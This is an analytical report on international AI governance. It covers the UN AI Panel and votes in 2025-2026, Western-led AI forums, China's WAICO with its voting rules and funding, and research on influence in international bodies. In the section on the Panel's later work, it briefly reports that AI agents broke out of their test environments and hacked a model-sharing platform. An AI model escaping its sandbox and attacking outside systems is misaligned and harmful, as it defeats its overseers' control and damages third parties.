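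The IAEA's history supports a modest start, but trust alone did not expand the agency's powers. After the Gulf War, inspectors learned that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme while the agency was checking its declared material, and this discovery led to the additional protocol of 1997. The agency also built its reputation mainly in countries without nuclear weapons. The five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which include the United States and China, accept inspections only at civilian sites they volunteer. An AI agency would most need to inspect labs in those two countries, so it could not spend decades earning trust elsewhere first.

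## The UN votes on artificial intelligence in 2025 and 2026

The UN's votes on AI in 2025 and 2026 concerned a panel of scientists, an annual conference and the wording of non-binding resolutions. Governments argued over who would control the panel and the conference, even though the UN has not yet asked them to let inspectors into AI labs. Their explanations are the most direct evidence of why some states distrust the UN on AI.

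### August 2025: adoption without a vote

On 26 August 2025 the General Assembly passed a resolution creating the UN AI Panel and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel publishes an annual report summarizing existing research on the opportunities, risks and effects of AI. The dialogue is an annual meeting where governments, companies and other groups discuss AI policy. UN members had promised both in the Global Digital Compact of 2024, which the United States accepted.

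No country requested a vote on the AI resolution. At the same meeting, the United States requested one on a routine text about cooperation with a group of former Soviet republics and cast the only vote against it, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. It could have opposed the AI text in the same way but chose not to, though this did not amount to support. In the Security Council a month later, Michael Kratsios rejected global governance of AI. The United States then joined Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi in voting against a resolution on military AI, although it had supported a similar one in 2024. It said the text risked leading to a "global governance regime", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*.

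Countries reached consensus on the Panel despite disagreeing about its independence. Tony Oweke, who negotiated for a bloc of 134 developing countries, describes the disagreement in *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (Oweke, 2026). The bloc wanted governments to have a loose supervisory link to the Panel and more say in nominating experts. Richer countries opposed any channel through which governments might influence it. Both sides wanted to keep large technology companies from influencing the Panel and to limit UN agencies, which compete for shrinking donations, to providing administrative help.

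Negotiators settled the disagreement mostly by leaving out details. According to CADE's *Second revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025), the June 2025 draft already had fewer details about both bodies than earlier versions. The final resolution does not specify how the Panel should adopt its rules of procedure. At the IPCC, the climate science body, a plenary of all member states decides such rules, including those on conflicts of interest. The UN AI Panel's two co-chairs and up to three vice-chairs must both write and apply the rules.

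### How the UN chose the 40 members

Under the resolution, no more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation, UN employees may not join, and members must disclose conflicts of interest. An open call drew more than 2,600 candidates. The ITU, UNESCO and the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies reviewed them, and Guterres then recommended 40 people for three-year terms.

The nationality limit matters most to the United States and China, which have many more AI specialists than other countries. Each has two members. The Associated Press reported that the Americans are Vipin Kumar of the University of Minnesota and Martha Palmer, a retired University of Colorado linguist, and that the Chinese members are Song Haitao and Wang Jian.

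Limiting members by nationality does not restrict influence through employers. Oweke counts four members whose main jobs are at large American technology companies. Since both American members come from universities, these four must count towards other countries' totals. The affiliation limit stops any one company from having more than two members but does not limit the industry's total number of members.

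When the list reached the General Assembly, states had little choice. The list had 40 names for 40 seats, like a closed slate at the Human Rights Council, and states had to accept or reject them all together.

### February 2026: 117 votes to 2

On 12 February 2026 the United States requested a recorded vote on the list. The Assembly approved the list by 117 votes to 2. Paraguay and the United States voted against it, Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and another 72 members did not vote. America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did China and Russia.

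The United States objected mainly that the UN was exceeding its mandate. The American delegate, Lauren Lovelace, called the Panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach" and urged the UN to concentrate on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid. Lovelace also said that the United States would not cede authority over AI to bodies that "may be influenced by authoritarian regimes", and criticized the "non-transparent way" in which the UN had chosen the Panel's members.

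The objection to the mandate is hard to reconcile with earlier American policy. In 2024 the United States wrote the first General Assembly resolution on AI, as Oweke pointed out in an interview for *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). A new administration may change that policy, but the UN took up the subject with American support.

The Panel's membership does little to support the charge of authoritarian influence. Two members are Chinese and one is Russian. The co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist whose government prosecuted her. A panel that Beijing controlled would probably not have chosen either of them.

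The complaint about transparency has more merit, because UN officials narrowed 2,600 candidates to 40 and the Assembly voted only on those 40. However, an American leads the ITU, one of the reviewing bodies.

Ukraine's objection was much narrower. Its delegate supported the Panel but had "serious reservations" about Russia's nominee, the AI regulation expert Andrei Neznamov, because he works at a state-owned bank. The bank, Sberbank, develops Russia's GigaChat language model, so it has a commercial interest in what the Panel concludes about such models.

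That is a reasonable concern, but it applies equally to the four members who work for American technology companies, whom Ukraine did not mention. Ukraine was at war with Russia and would probably have opposed any nominee so close to the Russian state. It could not vote against one name without also rejecting the other 39, which may explain why it abstained. It also joined an EU statement asking members to uphold the Panel's independence.

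Some supporters of the Panel also wanted to influence how it would work. The British delegate asked its members to agree on how they would use evidence and handle disagreements, and to publish those procedures. This would make it easier to see whether governments were influencing the Panel. According to the United Nations, China's delegate urged the Panel to make capacity-building (help for countries that lack AI skills and infrastructure) a "core issue". That was an attempt by a government to set the Panel's priorities, although many developing countries want the same thing.

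### The Panel's first report and the Geneva meeting

The Panel published a preliminary report on 1 July 2026 and is due to publish its first full report in 2027. The Panel warned that safeguards could not keep pace with AI capabilities, according to the United Nations (2026). It also found that the United States controls around three-quarters of the computing power behind the leading AI systems, and that two countries together control about 90 percent, according to The Next Web's *UN’s first global AI science panel* (2026).

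A week later, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) argued in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* that readers could not check whether the Panel was independent. The Panel had named its donors as Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund based on technology wealth, but had not published the amounts, any conditions or the interests of individual members. The European Medicines Agency publishes its experts' declarations of interests in a searchable database, while the IPCC keeps them confidential and has a committee review them.

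Tucker and colleagues also criticized the Panel's methods:

- The Panel warned that developers often assess the safety of their own systems, but relied heavily on developers' evidence itself.
- It presented a broad consensus and noted only that "no member endorses every point", although its task includes recording disagreements.
- It emphasized frontier AI and catastrophic risk, which are research interests of some of its best-known members, without explaining how it had ranked its topics.

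Tucker and colleagues wrote that none of this was evidence of capture. Dignum had served on the UN advisory body that proposed the Panel, and the site that published the article has received money from the Omidyar Network. Tucker and colleagues also wrote that the Panel's secretariat is now in the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies. This should worry the governments that negotiated the resolution, which, according to Oweke, did not want that office to run the secretariat.

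The Manushya Foundation, a human rights group, said that the Panel duplicated the work of UNESCO and the ITU. In *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration But UN's Vision Entrenches It*, McNeil (2026) argued that the UN's wider plans reinforced the concentration of power that the Panel had criticized.

The Panel's later work is more reassuring about its independence from industry. *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), by the NYU Center on International Cooperation, reports that the Panel published a brief in September on a July incident in which AI agents built by OpenAI broke out of their test environments and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Panel's members employed by technology companies evidently did not prevent it from describing a leading American lab's failure.

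The first Global Dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. Stokel-Walker reports that it drew more than 3,000 participants, including delegations from 163 countries. That is 46 more countries than had voted for the Panel's members in February, so many of the states that did not vote were still interested. Oweke complained, however, that technology companies had called on governments to cooperate on AI safety but "failed to show up in any meaningful ways" when the UN discussed it.

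### November 2026: the Russian draft

In late November 2026 the General Assembly's Second Committee, where all members discuss economic and development questions, approved a Russian draft on AI governance by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) gives these figures, citing a UN press release, and dates the vote to 25 November. Russian media were reporting the result before midnight New York time on 24 November, so the vote took place no later than that day.

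Russian media also gave a different number of abstentions, 42 instead of the UN's 47. The UN's figure is more likely to be right because it puts the number of participating states at 183, the same as in the committee's vote on a text about sand and dust storms. The full Assembly is due to consider the draft in December.

The draft states that AI should not become the exclusive privilege of a few states or companies and that developing countries should have wider access to it, according to Sputnik's *尽管西方反对，俄罗斯仍在联合国推动通过一项人工智能决议* (2026). It would also affirm the UN's role in discussing AI and support the Panel and the Dialogue. Kommersant's *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026) reported that Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-sponsored it. The draft excludes military uses of AI, which were the subject of the resolution that Russia opposed in 2025.

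Western opposition is hard to explain by these general aims. The draft requires respect for human rights throughout the life cycle of AI systems, for example, in nearly the same words as the resolution the United States wrote in 2024. Most of the opponents in fact complained about procedure:

- **Ireland**, speaking for the EU, said that the draft departed from an earlier commitment and tried to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before the real discussions had begun.
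- **Canada**, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, called its objections mainly procedural.
- **Britain** said the vote showed that the text did not have consensus.
- **The United States** objected to the content, saying that the draft favoured particular technologies and approaches.

Japan, Norway, Switzerland and Paraguay also voted no.

Russia replied that the draft did not duplicate any existing process. According to Sputnik's *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026), Russia's deputy UN ambassador, Dmitry Chumakov, said Western states were using pretexts to delay decisions. He also said the draft's supporters did not want "a handful of states and corporations" to decide how they use digital technology.

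Chumakov's suspicion is partly plausible, since governments often use procedural objections to avoid arguing against a popular aim such as wider access. But the procedural concern was real, and Mexico shared it, voting for the draft while asking other members to respect the mandates the Assembly had already given the Panel and the Dialogue. The wording of a resolution that "supports" a body can also change how the body's purpose is interpreted, and Russia would have chosen that wording.

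The Western opponents were not hostile to all UN work on technology. A year earlier, the same committee had approved a text on digital technology by 174 votes to 2, with the United States and Argentina against and Israel abstaining, according to UN records. Some of the 57 states that voted no in 2026 probably distrusted the draft because Russia had written it.

### Four objections with different remedies

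The American objection in February was about the UN's authority, so replacing some of the 40 members or writing better conflict-of-interest rules would not have answered it.

Ukraine accepted the UN's authority but distrusted one nominee. Requiring members to withdraw from discussions involving their employers' interests would have met much of its concern. A separate vote on each nominee would also have done so, but states could then have rejected experts merely for being Russian, American or Israeli.

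The EU and Canada distrusted how Russia had put the draft forward. They might have accepted similar wording from neutral negotiators after longer talks. Spain and Costa Rica had led the negotiations on the 2025 resolution, and nobody asked for a vote on the result. The American complaint in November about favoured technologies was different because redrafting a few paragraphs might have resolved it.

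Most of the 57 governments that opposed Russia's draft in November had supported the Panel nine months earlier, so the total number of no votes does not measure opposition to international AI governance.

### States, people and computing power

The November vote is the best evidence from the UN's AI debates that the fear of being outvoted is justified. A majority approved a text that the United States, the EU and Japan all opposed. None of the 79 states in favour, except possibly China, has frontier AI labs.

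News reports name only some of the states on each side, so each side's share of the world's population and computing power is an estimate. The table uses UN population estimates and the Panel's figures for computing power, and it treats China as the second of the Panel's two leading countries.

| Group | States | Share of world population | Share of AI computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named supporters: Russia, its four co-sponsors and Mexico | 6 | About 4% | Under 10% |
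| The same states, if China also voted yes | 7 | About 21% | About 15–25% |
| The same states, if China and India both voted yes | 8 | About 39% | About 15–25% |
| Named opponents: the United States, the EU, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Japan, Norway, Switzerland and Paraguay | 36 | About 13% | At least 75% |

If China and India were among the 73 countries that voted yes, those countries probably had more than half of the world's population. They had at most about a quarter of the computing power, because the United States has about three quarters.

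The result also depended on the voting rule. Of the 136 states that voted yes or no, 58 percent were in favour, enough for a simple majority. Under a two-thirds rule, the draft would have needed 91 votes and failed. If votes had been weighted by computing power, the United States alone could have defeated the draft and, in February, blocked the appointment of the Panel's members, which 117 states supported.

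Developing countries were divided on the draft, so the vote does not show that they form a permanent majority against the West. In total, 79 states voted yes and 104 voted no or abstained. Even if all 79 yes votes came from Oweke's bloc of 134 developing countries, 55 of its members did not support the draft. Paraguay, a member of the bloc, voted against it. Zambia abstained because developing countries had no secure funding to take part properly in the second Global Dialogue. A government with frontier labs could still lose important votes under this rule, but its opponents would have to assemble a new majority each time.

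### Does it matter if the texts bind nobody?

None of these votes gave the UN any power over an AI lab. The Panel cannot set rules, enforce standards or prescribe policy, according to UNRIC's *UN AI panel begins work on global impact study*. General Assembly resolutions on AI are recommendations, and the Dialogue is a meeting. So nobody had asked the United States to "cede authority" when it refused to do so.

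The United States has a better argument about what the Panel and the Dialogue may lead to. Kratsios told the Security Council in September 2026 that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to the NYU Center on International Cooperation. Oweke, who helped create both bodies, expects UN members to review them in 2027 or 2028 and says they could then "potentially give it more teeth". Such drift is therefore possible, but it would require another decision by governments. The United States could oppose that decision but could not veto it in the General Assembly.

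Developing countries argue that people affected by AI should have some say in its rules, even if their countries build none of the leading systems. In June 2026, for example, the US Commerce Department forced Anthropic to disable two of its models worldwide for 18 days, as Tucker and colleagues recount. Customers in other countries lost access because of a US decision their governments had no part in. The models also work well in only a few of the world's roughly 7,000 languages. National laws offer little help to countries without labs, because the companies and their computers are mostly abroad.

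Nighat Dad, a Pakistani digital rights lawyer who has advised the UN on AI, told Stokel-Walker that only a few AI companies and their home governments can slow AI development. Dad thinks the UN can at least ensure that the rest of the world is more than the place where they compete.

People affected by AI have a strong case for a say in how it is governed, but that does not by itself justify equal votes for states, because governments do not always speak for those people. North Korea co-sponsored a text about human rights in AI while allowing its own citizens almost no internet access. Zambia also made the point that a vote is of limited use to a government that cannot pay for experts to attend the negotiations.

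Interest in AI has grown much faster than agreement on it. In September 2026, 128 delegations mentioned AI in the General Assembly's annual debate, up from five in 2022, according to Xinhua's *UN General Assembly concludes general debate* (2026). On 23 November, Guterres called on countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight, as Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). The Second Committee's split over the Russian draft became public less than two days later. By then China had founded its own AI organization, WAICO, in Shanghai.

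## Chinese and Russian distrust of Western-led AI forums, and the Shanghai alternative

China founded the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) after complaining for years that Western governments were writing the rules for AI among themselves. Russia has the same complaint and signed WAICO's founding agreement. Western governments usually invited China to their AI summits but left it out of the smaller groups that test models, and they left Russia out of nearly everything.

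### What Chinese and Russian officials object to

In October 2023, two weeks before Britain hosted the first international summit on AI safety, the Chinese government published its Global AI Governance Initiative, in which it opposed "drawing ideological lines or forming exclusive groups" to obstruct other countries' AI development. "Drawing ideological lines" is aimed at forums that admit only states with certain values, usually democracy and human rights.

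Chinese officials also say that Western governments use security as an excuse to hold China back. In the same document, China objected to "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the AI supply chain. The United States had restricted exports of advanced chips to China a year earlier. The charge is partly right, since Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, said in September 2022 that the United States had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in such chips. But the United States imposed the controls under its own law, without involving any AI summit or safety institute, so they are weak evidence against the forums.

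Premier Li Qiang warned in Shanghai in July 2025 that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies, Reuters reported. In the same speech, he proposed the organization that became WAICO, according to China Daily's *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025). China is one of the few countries with frontier labs, so Li's warning is more convincing as a complaint on behalf of countries that have none.

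Russian officials worry more about dependence on foreign technology. In November 2023, President Vladimir Putin told a Moscow conference that Western AI models often ignored Russian culture and that their dominance in Russia would be "unacceptable, dangerous and inadmissible". Russia's deputy UN ambassador made a related complaint when defending the Russian draft of November 2026.

Russia would not necessarily accept a more inclusive regulator. In July 2023 another Russian diplomat, Dmitry Polyanskiy, told the Security Council that Russia opposed supranational bodies to oversee AI, a position close to the American one.

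### How the forums treated China

The table covers the main forums that Western governments led or helped to start. India hosted the most recent summit, in 2026.

| Forum | Who took part | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global Partnership on AI, founded in 2020 and now part of the OECD | 44 countries by 2024 | Not a member | Not a member |
| G7 Hiroshima process, 2023 | The G7 and the EU wrote the code; about 50 countries support it | Outside | Outside |
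| Bletchley summit, 2023 | 28 countries and the EU signed | Signed | Not invited |
| Seoul summit, 2024 | 27 countries and the EU signed the ministers' statement | Attended but did not sign | Did not sign |
| Paris summit, 2025 | About 60 countries signed | Signed | Did not sign |
| New Delhi summit, 2026 | More than 80 countries endorsed the declaration | Endorsed | Took part |
| Network of AI safety institutes, 2024 | Nine countries and the EU | Not a member | Not a member |

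The OECD's members are mostly rich democracies. The founders of its AI partnership tied membership to human rights and "shared democratic values", the kind of entry test that China objects to. China and Russia had both endorsed the G20's AI principles in 2019, which the G20 had taken from an OECD text, but they could not join the group that developed that text further.

The Hiroshima process was more exclusive at first. Seven rich democracies and the EU wrote its code of conduct for companies that build advanced AI. Other governments, including India, Kenya and Singapore, joined a group that supports the code after the text was finished.

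Prime Minister Rishi Sunak invited China to the November 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park over the objections of some members of his own party, arguing that there could be "no serious strategy for AI" without trying to engage all the leading AI powers. China's vice-minister of science and technology, Wu Zhaohui, told the summit that countries of all sizes had equal rights to develop and use AI. China signed the summit's declaration.

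Before the summit, however, the deputy prime minister, Oliver Dowden, had said that China might not be suited to sessions for like-minded countries. On the second day, a smaller group of governments agreed with leading AI companies on a practical plan for dealing with risk, under which governments would help test new models before release. China, which had joined the general statement about risk, was not part of this group.

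China's signature is sometimes missing from a statement because China declined to sign, not because it was excluded. It attended the ministers' session in Seoul in May 2024 but chose not to sign their statement, although the Chinese company Zhipu AI signed a separate set of safety commitments. In Paris in February 2025, China signed a statement that the United States and Britain refused to sign.

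China has a better case against the network of AI safety institutes, which excludes it. The institutes are government bodies that test advanced models, and they formed the network in San Francisco in November 2024 to compare methods. The members came from Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. They had a serious reason to be cautious about including China, because a test of whether a model can help build a biological weapon may itself contain dangerous knowledge. But Chinese companies make the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter, and testers who never meet their Chinese counterparts may learn late about dangers in those models.

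On 9 November 2026, six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, committing to outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents. The signatories included France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. China, the United States, Google and Meta did not sign, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The call is weak evidence for the Chinese complaint about a Western bloc, since the leading Western power also stayed out.

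### Why Russia was absent

Russia's exclusion began before governments paid much attention to AI. After Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, the other G8 members suspended it and became the G7. The OECD put Russia's membership application on hold that year and ended it in 2022, after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The Council of Europe, a human rights organization separate from the EU, expelled Russia in March 2022, shortly before the Council's members began negotiating a treaty on AI.

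Russian officials can fairly say that they had no part in writing these texts, but they cannot show that the entry rules were meant to hold back Russian AI, because Russia lost its place over its conduct towards Ukraine. Western governments also had less practical reason to make an exception for Russia than for China. Sunak's argument for inviting China, that a strategy needs the leading AI powers, did not apply to Russia because it has no frontier lab.

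India, a long-standing partner of Moscow, included Russia at the New Delhi summit in February 2026. Russia has also worked through BRICS, a group of large emerging economies that issued its own statement on AI governance in 2025. A forum can discuss AI safety with Russia present, but Ukraine and its allies would probably object to sharing sensitive test results with Russia.

### The 118 states with no part

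China and Russia often speak for developing countries, but the best-known figure on exclusion from AI forums supports those countries' complaint more than China's or Russia's. *Governing AI for Humanity*, the 2024 report of the UN's High-level Advisory Body on AI, examined seven major initiatives outside the UN. Seven countries, the members of the G7, had taken part in all of them, and 118 had taken part in none.

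The seven initiatives were the AI principles of the OECD and the G20, a declaration by the Global Partnership's ministers, a statement by G7 ministers, the Council of Europe's treaty talks, and the Bletchley and Seoul texts. Almost all of the 118 countries are in Africa, Asia, the Pacific, Latin America and the Caribbean. China and Russia are not among the 118 because both endorsed the G20 principles.

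The advisory body's figure leaves out UN agreements, including UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics, which nearly every country adopted. It also predates the Paris and New Delhi summits, where many more governments signed. And a country could be absent because nobody invited it, or because its government had no official to spare for AI, a problem that takes money for experts and travel to fix.

Even so, it is hard to defend a list that always includes the same seven rich countries and never includes most African ones. António Guterres made this point at the Shanghai conference in July 2026, saying that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

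### The case for small groups

Western governments reply that like-minded states can act faster and protect rights better. Some evidence supports the claim about speed. The G7 started the Hiroshima process in May 2023 and published its code of conduct that October. UN members promised a scientific panel in September 2024, and the panel published its preliminary report 22 months later.

Voluntary codes are quick to write, however. The Council of Europe opened its AI treaty for signature in September 2024. Konstantinos Magliveras, a Greek professor of international law, wrote after WAICO's founding that fewer than half of the eligible states had signed the treaty and none had ratified it. Only six governments had to agree on the Paris Call, and they still set no deadlines or common limits on risk.

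The argument about rights also has some merit. A government that jails its critics has reason to weaken any rule against using AI to find them. But the Council of Europe's negotiators weakened their own treaty without Russian or Chinese involvement. Under pressure from the United States and others, they let each country decide how to apply it to private companies and exempted national security. Like-minded states evidently disagree about which rights to protect, and at what cost to their industries.

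Small groups are most justified when their members exchange secrets. Six governments that trust one another can share details of a flaw in a frontier model on the day they find it. But that does not justify writing general standards in a small group and expecting 150 other countries to adopt them.

### WAICO's founding and membership

On 16 July 2026, representatives of 29 countries signed the agreement establishing WAICO in Shanghai, where the organization has its headquarters. Guterres attended. Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed for China and Maxim Oreshkin, a senior Kremlin official, signed for Russia, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026) notes that before that day no country had formally announced that it would join.

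Brunei, Iran, Sudan, Togo and Vietnam soon followed, signing on 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). By early August there were 37 members. *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, by SESEC, a European project that monitors Chinese standards policy, lists 16 in Asia (counting Russia), 13 in Africa, five in Latin America and the Caribbean, and three in Europe. In November Guo Jiakun, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, said there were 38, Xinhua reported.

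No G7 country has joined, and SESEC's list does not include India, Egypt, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, Singapore or the United Arab Emirates, all of which are outside the Western bloc and could contribute money or skills. India and the Emirates belong to BRICS, so not all of China's partners in that group have joined.

A Chinese government-linked centre quoted by SESEC estimated that the 37 members together have nearly half the world's population. The share is about 40 percent based on UN figures, and China accounts for more than two-fifths of that.

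WAICO has reached many countries that the earlier forums missed. Of its 37 members, 28 were among the 118 countries that took part in none of the seven earlier initiatives. But the other 90 had not joined WAICO by August.

Several members also belong to Western-led groups. Brazil, Senegal and Serbia are in the OECD partnership, and Kenya is in the network of safety institutes. These governments seem to be taking what each forum offers without choosing a side. A Kenyan official could learn model testing from the British institute and get training or cheap software through Shanghai.

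### How WAICO makes decisions

The founding agreement creates a Council and a Secretariat. Every member sits in the Council, which makes the decisions, meets in plenary session once a year and elects its own chair "with due regard to equitable geographical distribution". The Secretariat carries out the Council's decisions. There is no smaller executive board, although the Council may set up subsidiary bodies.

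Magliveras explains the voting rule, which works as follows:

1. At least two-thirds of all members must be present, or the Council cannot decide anything.
2. The Council tries to reach consensus.
3. If every effort fails, a proposal passes with two-thirds of the members present and voting.

Two-thirds of 37 members is 24.7, so a quorum is 25 countries. If exactly 25 attend and all of them vote, a proposal needs 17 votes, so 46 percent of the membership could decide for everyone. The table gives the figures for other sizes.

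| Members | Quorum | Votes needed if only a quorum attends | Votes needed if all attend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 29 | 20 | 14 | 20 |
| 37 | 25 | 17 | 25 |
| 38 | 26 | 18 | 26 |

Magliveras gives 13 votes for 29 members, but 13 is just short of two-thirds of 20 (13.3). If abstentions do not count as votes, as is usual in the UN, even fewer countries could carry a decision. If 25 attended and ten abstained, ten votes would be enough.

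China has one vote and no veto in the Shanghai body. If all 37 members voted, it would need 12 allies to block a proposal. On paper, this is more equal than the IMF, where the United States alone can block major changes. The rule favours small countries that attend regularly. A government that cannot afford to send a delegation to Shanghai would lose its influence, a problem Zambia complained of in the UN's AI talks.

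The early stage is riskier because the agreement takes effect after only three ratifications. China's legislature approved the first on 6 November 2026, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). If two of China's close partners ratified next, before other countries did, those three governments could adopt the rules of procedure and the financial regulations. Two of them would make a quorum, and Magliveras warns that one vote could then be enough, which would be true if the other country abstained. Later members would inherit those rules and need a two-thirds vote to change them.

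Membership is open to all states, and the agreement contains no test of values or political system. But the Council must approve each application, so existing members decide who joins and could turn away a country on bad terms with China.

### Money and staff

Members will pay annual contributions based on the classes of the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for mail, where each country chooses a class and pays the corresponding number of units. The Council may also consider each country's level of development and ability to pay. It has not yet set the scale, so China's share is unknown.

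WAICO may also accept money from other governments, international organizations, companies and individuals, and may earn revenue from joint projects. The Council must approve gifts, which may not distort the organization's purposes. These conditions are sensible, but neither limits how much one donor may give. A Chinese AI company could offer to fund a programme that trains officials from 30 countries to use its models. The Council might well approve because its members want the training, and the company could gain 30 countries as customers without breaking any rule.

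Less is known about WAICO's staff. In August 2026 SESEC reported that the organization was still settling its leadership and governance. The Council's hiring choices will decide how many officials come on loan from Chinese ministries and companies, and whether those officials can expect a career anywhere else. The location is also a worry, because Chinese police could detain a Chinese official working in Shanghai without waiting for them to return from abroad. When China detained Meng Hongwei, the Chinese president of Interpol, it had to wait until he flew home from France.

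The United States also has this kind of power as a host. It refused visas to Palestinian leaders who wanted to attend the General Assembly in New York in September 2025, so Chinese diplomats could reasonably question whether Shanghai is less neutral than New York. A headquarters in a country without a frontier AI lab would reassure both sides more than one in either city.

### A comparison of fifteen AI instruments

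The paper *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (Guey, Bougault and colleagues, 2026), published a month before the signing, is the most systematic attempt to place WAICO among its competitors. It compares 15 international texts and institutions on AI. Four of its five authors work at Tsinghua University in Beijing and the fifth works in Rio de Janeiro.

They read each body's public documents and scored three things. The first was how widely it admits members, from 0 for a closed club to 1 for a body open to every state. The second was how much machinery it has, with one point each for a charter, a secretariat, a budget, voting rules and a defined membership. For the third, they gave scores of 0, 0.5 or 1 for the emphasis on various principles and combined five of them:

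orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety)

A positive score therefore means that a text stresses sovereignty and development, and a negative score that it stresses rights and safety. These are some of the results:

| Body or text | Orientation | Breadth of membership | Machinery (0–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| WAICO, as proposed | +2.0 | 1.00 | 1 |
| China's 2023 initiative | +1.5 | 1.00 | 1 |
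| UNESCO recommendation | +1.0 | 1.00 | 3 |
| UN AI Panel and Global Dialogue | 0.0 | 1.00 | 3 |
| Global Partnership on AI | −1.0 | 0.50 | 4 |
| Network of AI safety institutes | −1.0 | 0.25 | 3 |
| G7 Hiroshima process | −1.5 | 0.30 | 3 |
| EU AI Act | −2.0 | 0.33 | 5 |

All eight Western or like-minded bodies had negative scores, and none focused mainly on development. Guey and colleagues concluded that WAICO would be the first standing organization to combine membership open to any state, no test of values and an agenda focused on development. Only China's 2023 initiative, a declaration rather than an organization, occupied the same position.

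The contrast between Western and Chinese priorities is probably real, but the claim that WAICO's position was empty depends on small judgements. UNESCO's recommendation has the same breadth of membership and the same top score for development. Its orientation score is only half a point below that of China's initiative, the smallest step in the scoring. If one principle had been scored slightly differently, UNESCO could have shared the position. The paper also does not test whether independent scorers would reach the same results.

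Another weakness of the formula is that it treats rights and development as opposites, so a text that strongly supports both can get the same score as one that mentions neither. The UN AI Panel and Global Dialogue score zero although they give development the highest emphasis, because rights and safety cancel it out. A developing country may want both cheap access to AI and protection from surveillance by its own government, but the index cannot show that combination.

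The study predates WAICO's charter, so its finding that the organization had almost no machinery is out of date. The charter provides for a secretariat, contributions, voting rules and membership, although much of this exists only on paper. The study also predicted that most members would be developing countries absent from Western bodies, that the charter would set no political condition, and that few members would belong to the Global Partnership. All three predictions have held so far, and only Brazil, Senegal and Serbia belong to both WAICO and the Global Partnership.

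### Whether WAICO answers the charge of capture

WAICO addresses one part of the Chinese complaint well. Countries that Western governments left out have an equal vote and can join without a test of their political systems. President Xi Jinping described WAICO as a response to the call of the Global South, and governments including those of Brazil and Indonesia evidently saw some value in it.

WAICO does much less to answer the fear that one country will control an AI organization. China proposed it, hosts its headquarters, ratified first and is the only member with frontier labs. In a body that included the United States, other countries could play the two AI powers off against each other. WAICO has no second supplier of comparable technology, so a government that depends on Chinese models may hesitate to vote against China even though the rules allow it.

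WAICO's functions give it practical importance as well as prestige. It is meant to match supply and demand for AI among members, of which China will be by far the largest supplier, and to coordinate technical standards. SESEC asks whether the open structure will lead to real pluralism or to members adopting Chinese-led standards in practice. European standards bodies have a commercial interest in that question, but it is reasonable given Chinese companies' success with facial recognition standards at the ITU.

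Chinese influence would not by itself amount to capture. If members joined to get Chinese technology and training and receive it on fair terms, WAICO is doing what they agreed to. It would be capture if, for example, the Secretariat hid a security flaw in a Chinese model or steered members away from a cheaper Brazilian or American product. Members would then have grounds to complain, because the agreement commits WAICO to a "non-discriminatory environment" for AI.

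China's defenders can point out that the Western forums have the same weakness. In the network of safety institutes, only the United States had several frontier labs, and its partners depended on American companies for access to models. Each power has built or joined groups in which the other cannot outvote it. Outsiders therefore have little reason to trust either side's reports on the leading member's labs.

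WAICO will not produce such reports soon, because its listed functions cover only civilian AI and do not include inspecting companies. Its equal votes do not help an American official who worries about an unsafe Chinese model, nor does the institutes' network help a Chinese official with the opposite worry. The first useful evidence about WAICO's independence will be the nationality and previous employer of the Secretariat's head, China's share of the first budget, and whether the Council ever adopts a decision that China voted against.

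## What studies of many organizations show about influence and bias

WAICO is too new to have a record, and news coverage of older organizations focuses mostly on what has gone wrong. Researchers can reduce this bias by looking for patterns across all votes, loans, senior appointments or exits over several decades.

### Aid and loans for Security Council votes

Ten of the 15 members of the UN Security Council serve two-year terms. The permanent members need some of these temporary members' votes to pass a resolution. A temporary member cannot run for immediate re-election, so researchers can compare the same country with and without a valuable vote.

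*How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?* (Kuziemko and Werker, 2006) compared American aid to developing countries when they were on the Council and when they were not, from 1946 to 2001. Aid rose by 59 percent on average, or about $16 million a year, while a country was on the Council. The paper also ranked years by how many *New York Times* articles mentioned the Council. Aid hardly rose in the third of years with the fewest articles, and it rose by nearly 170 percent in the third with the most.

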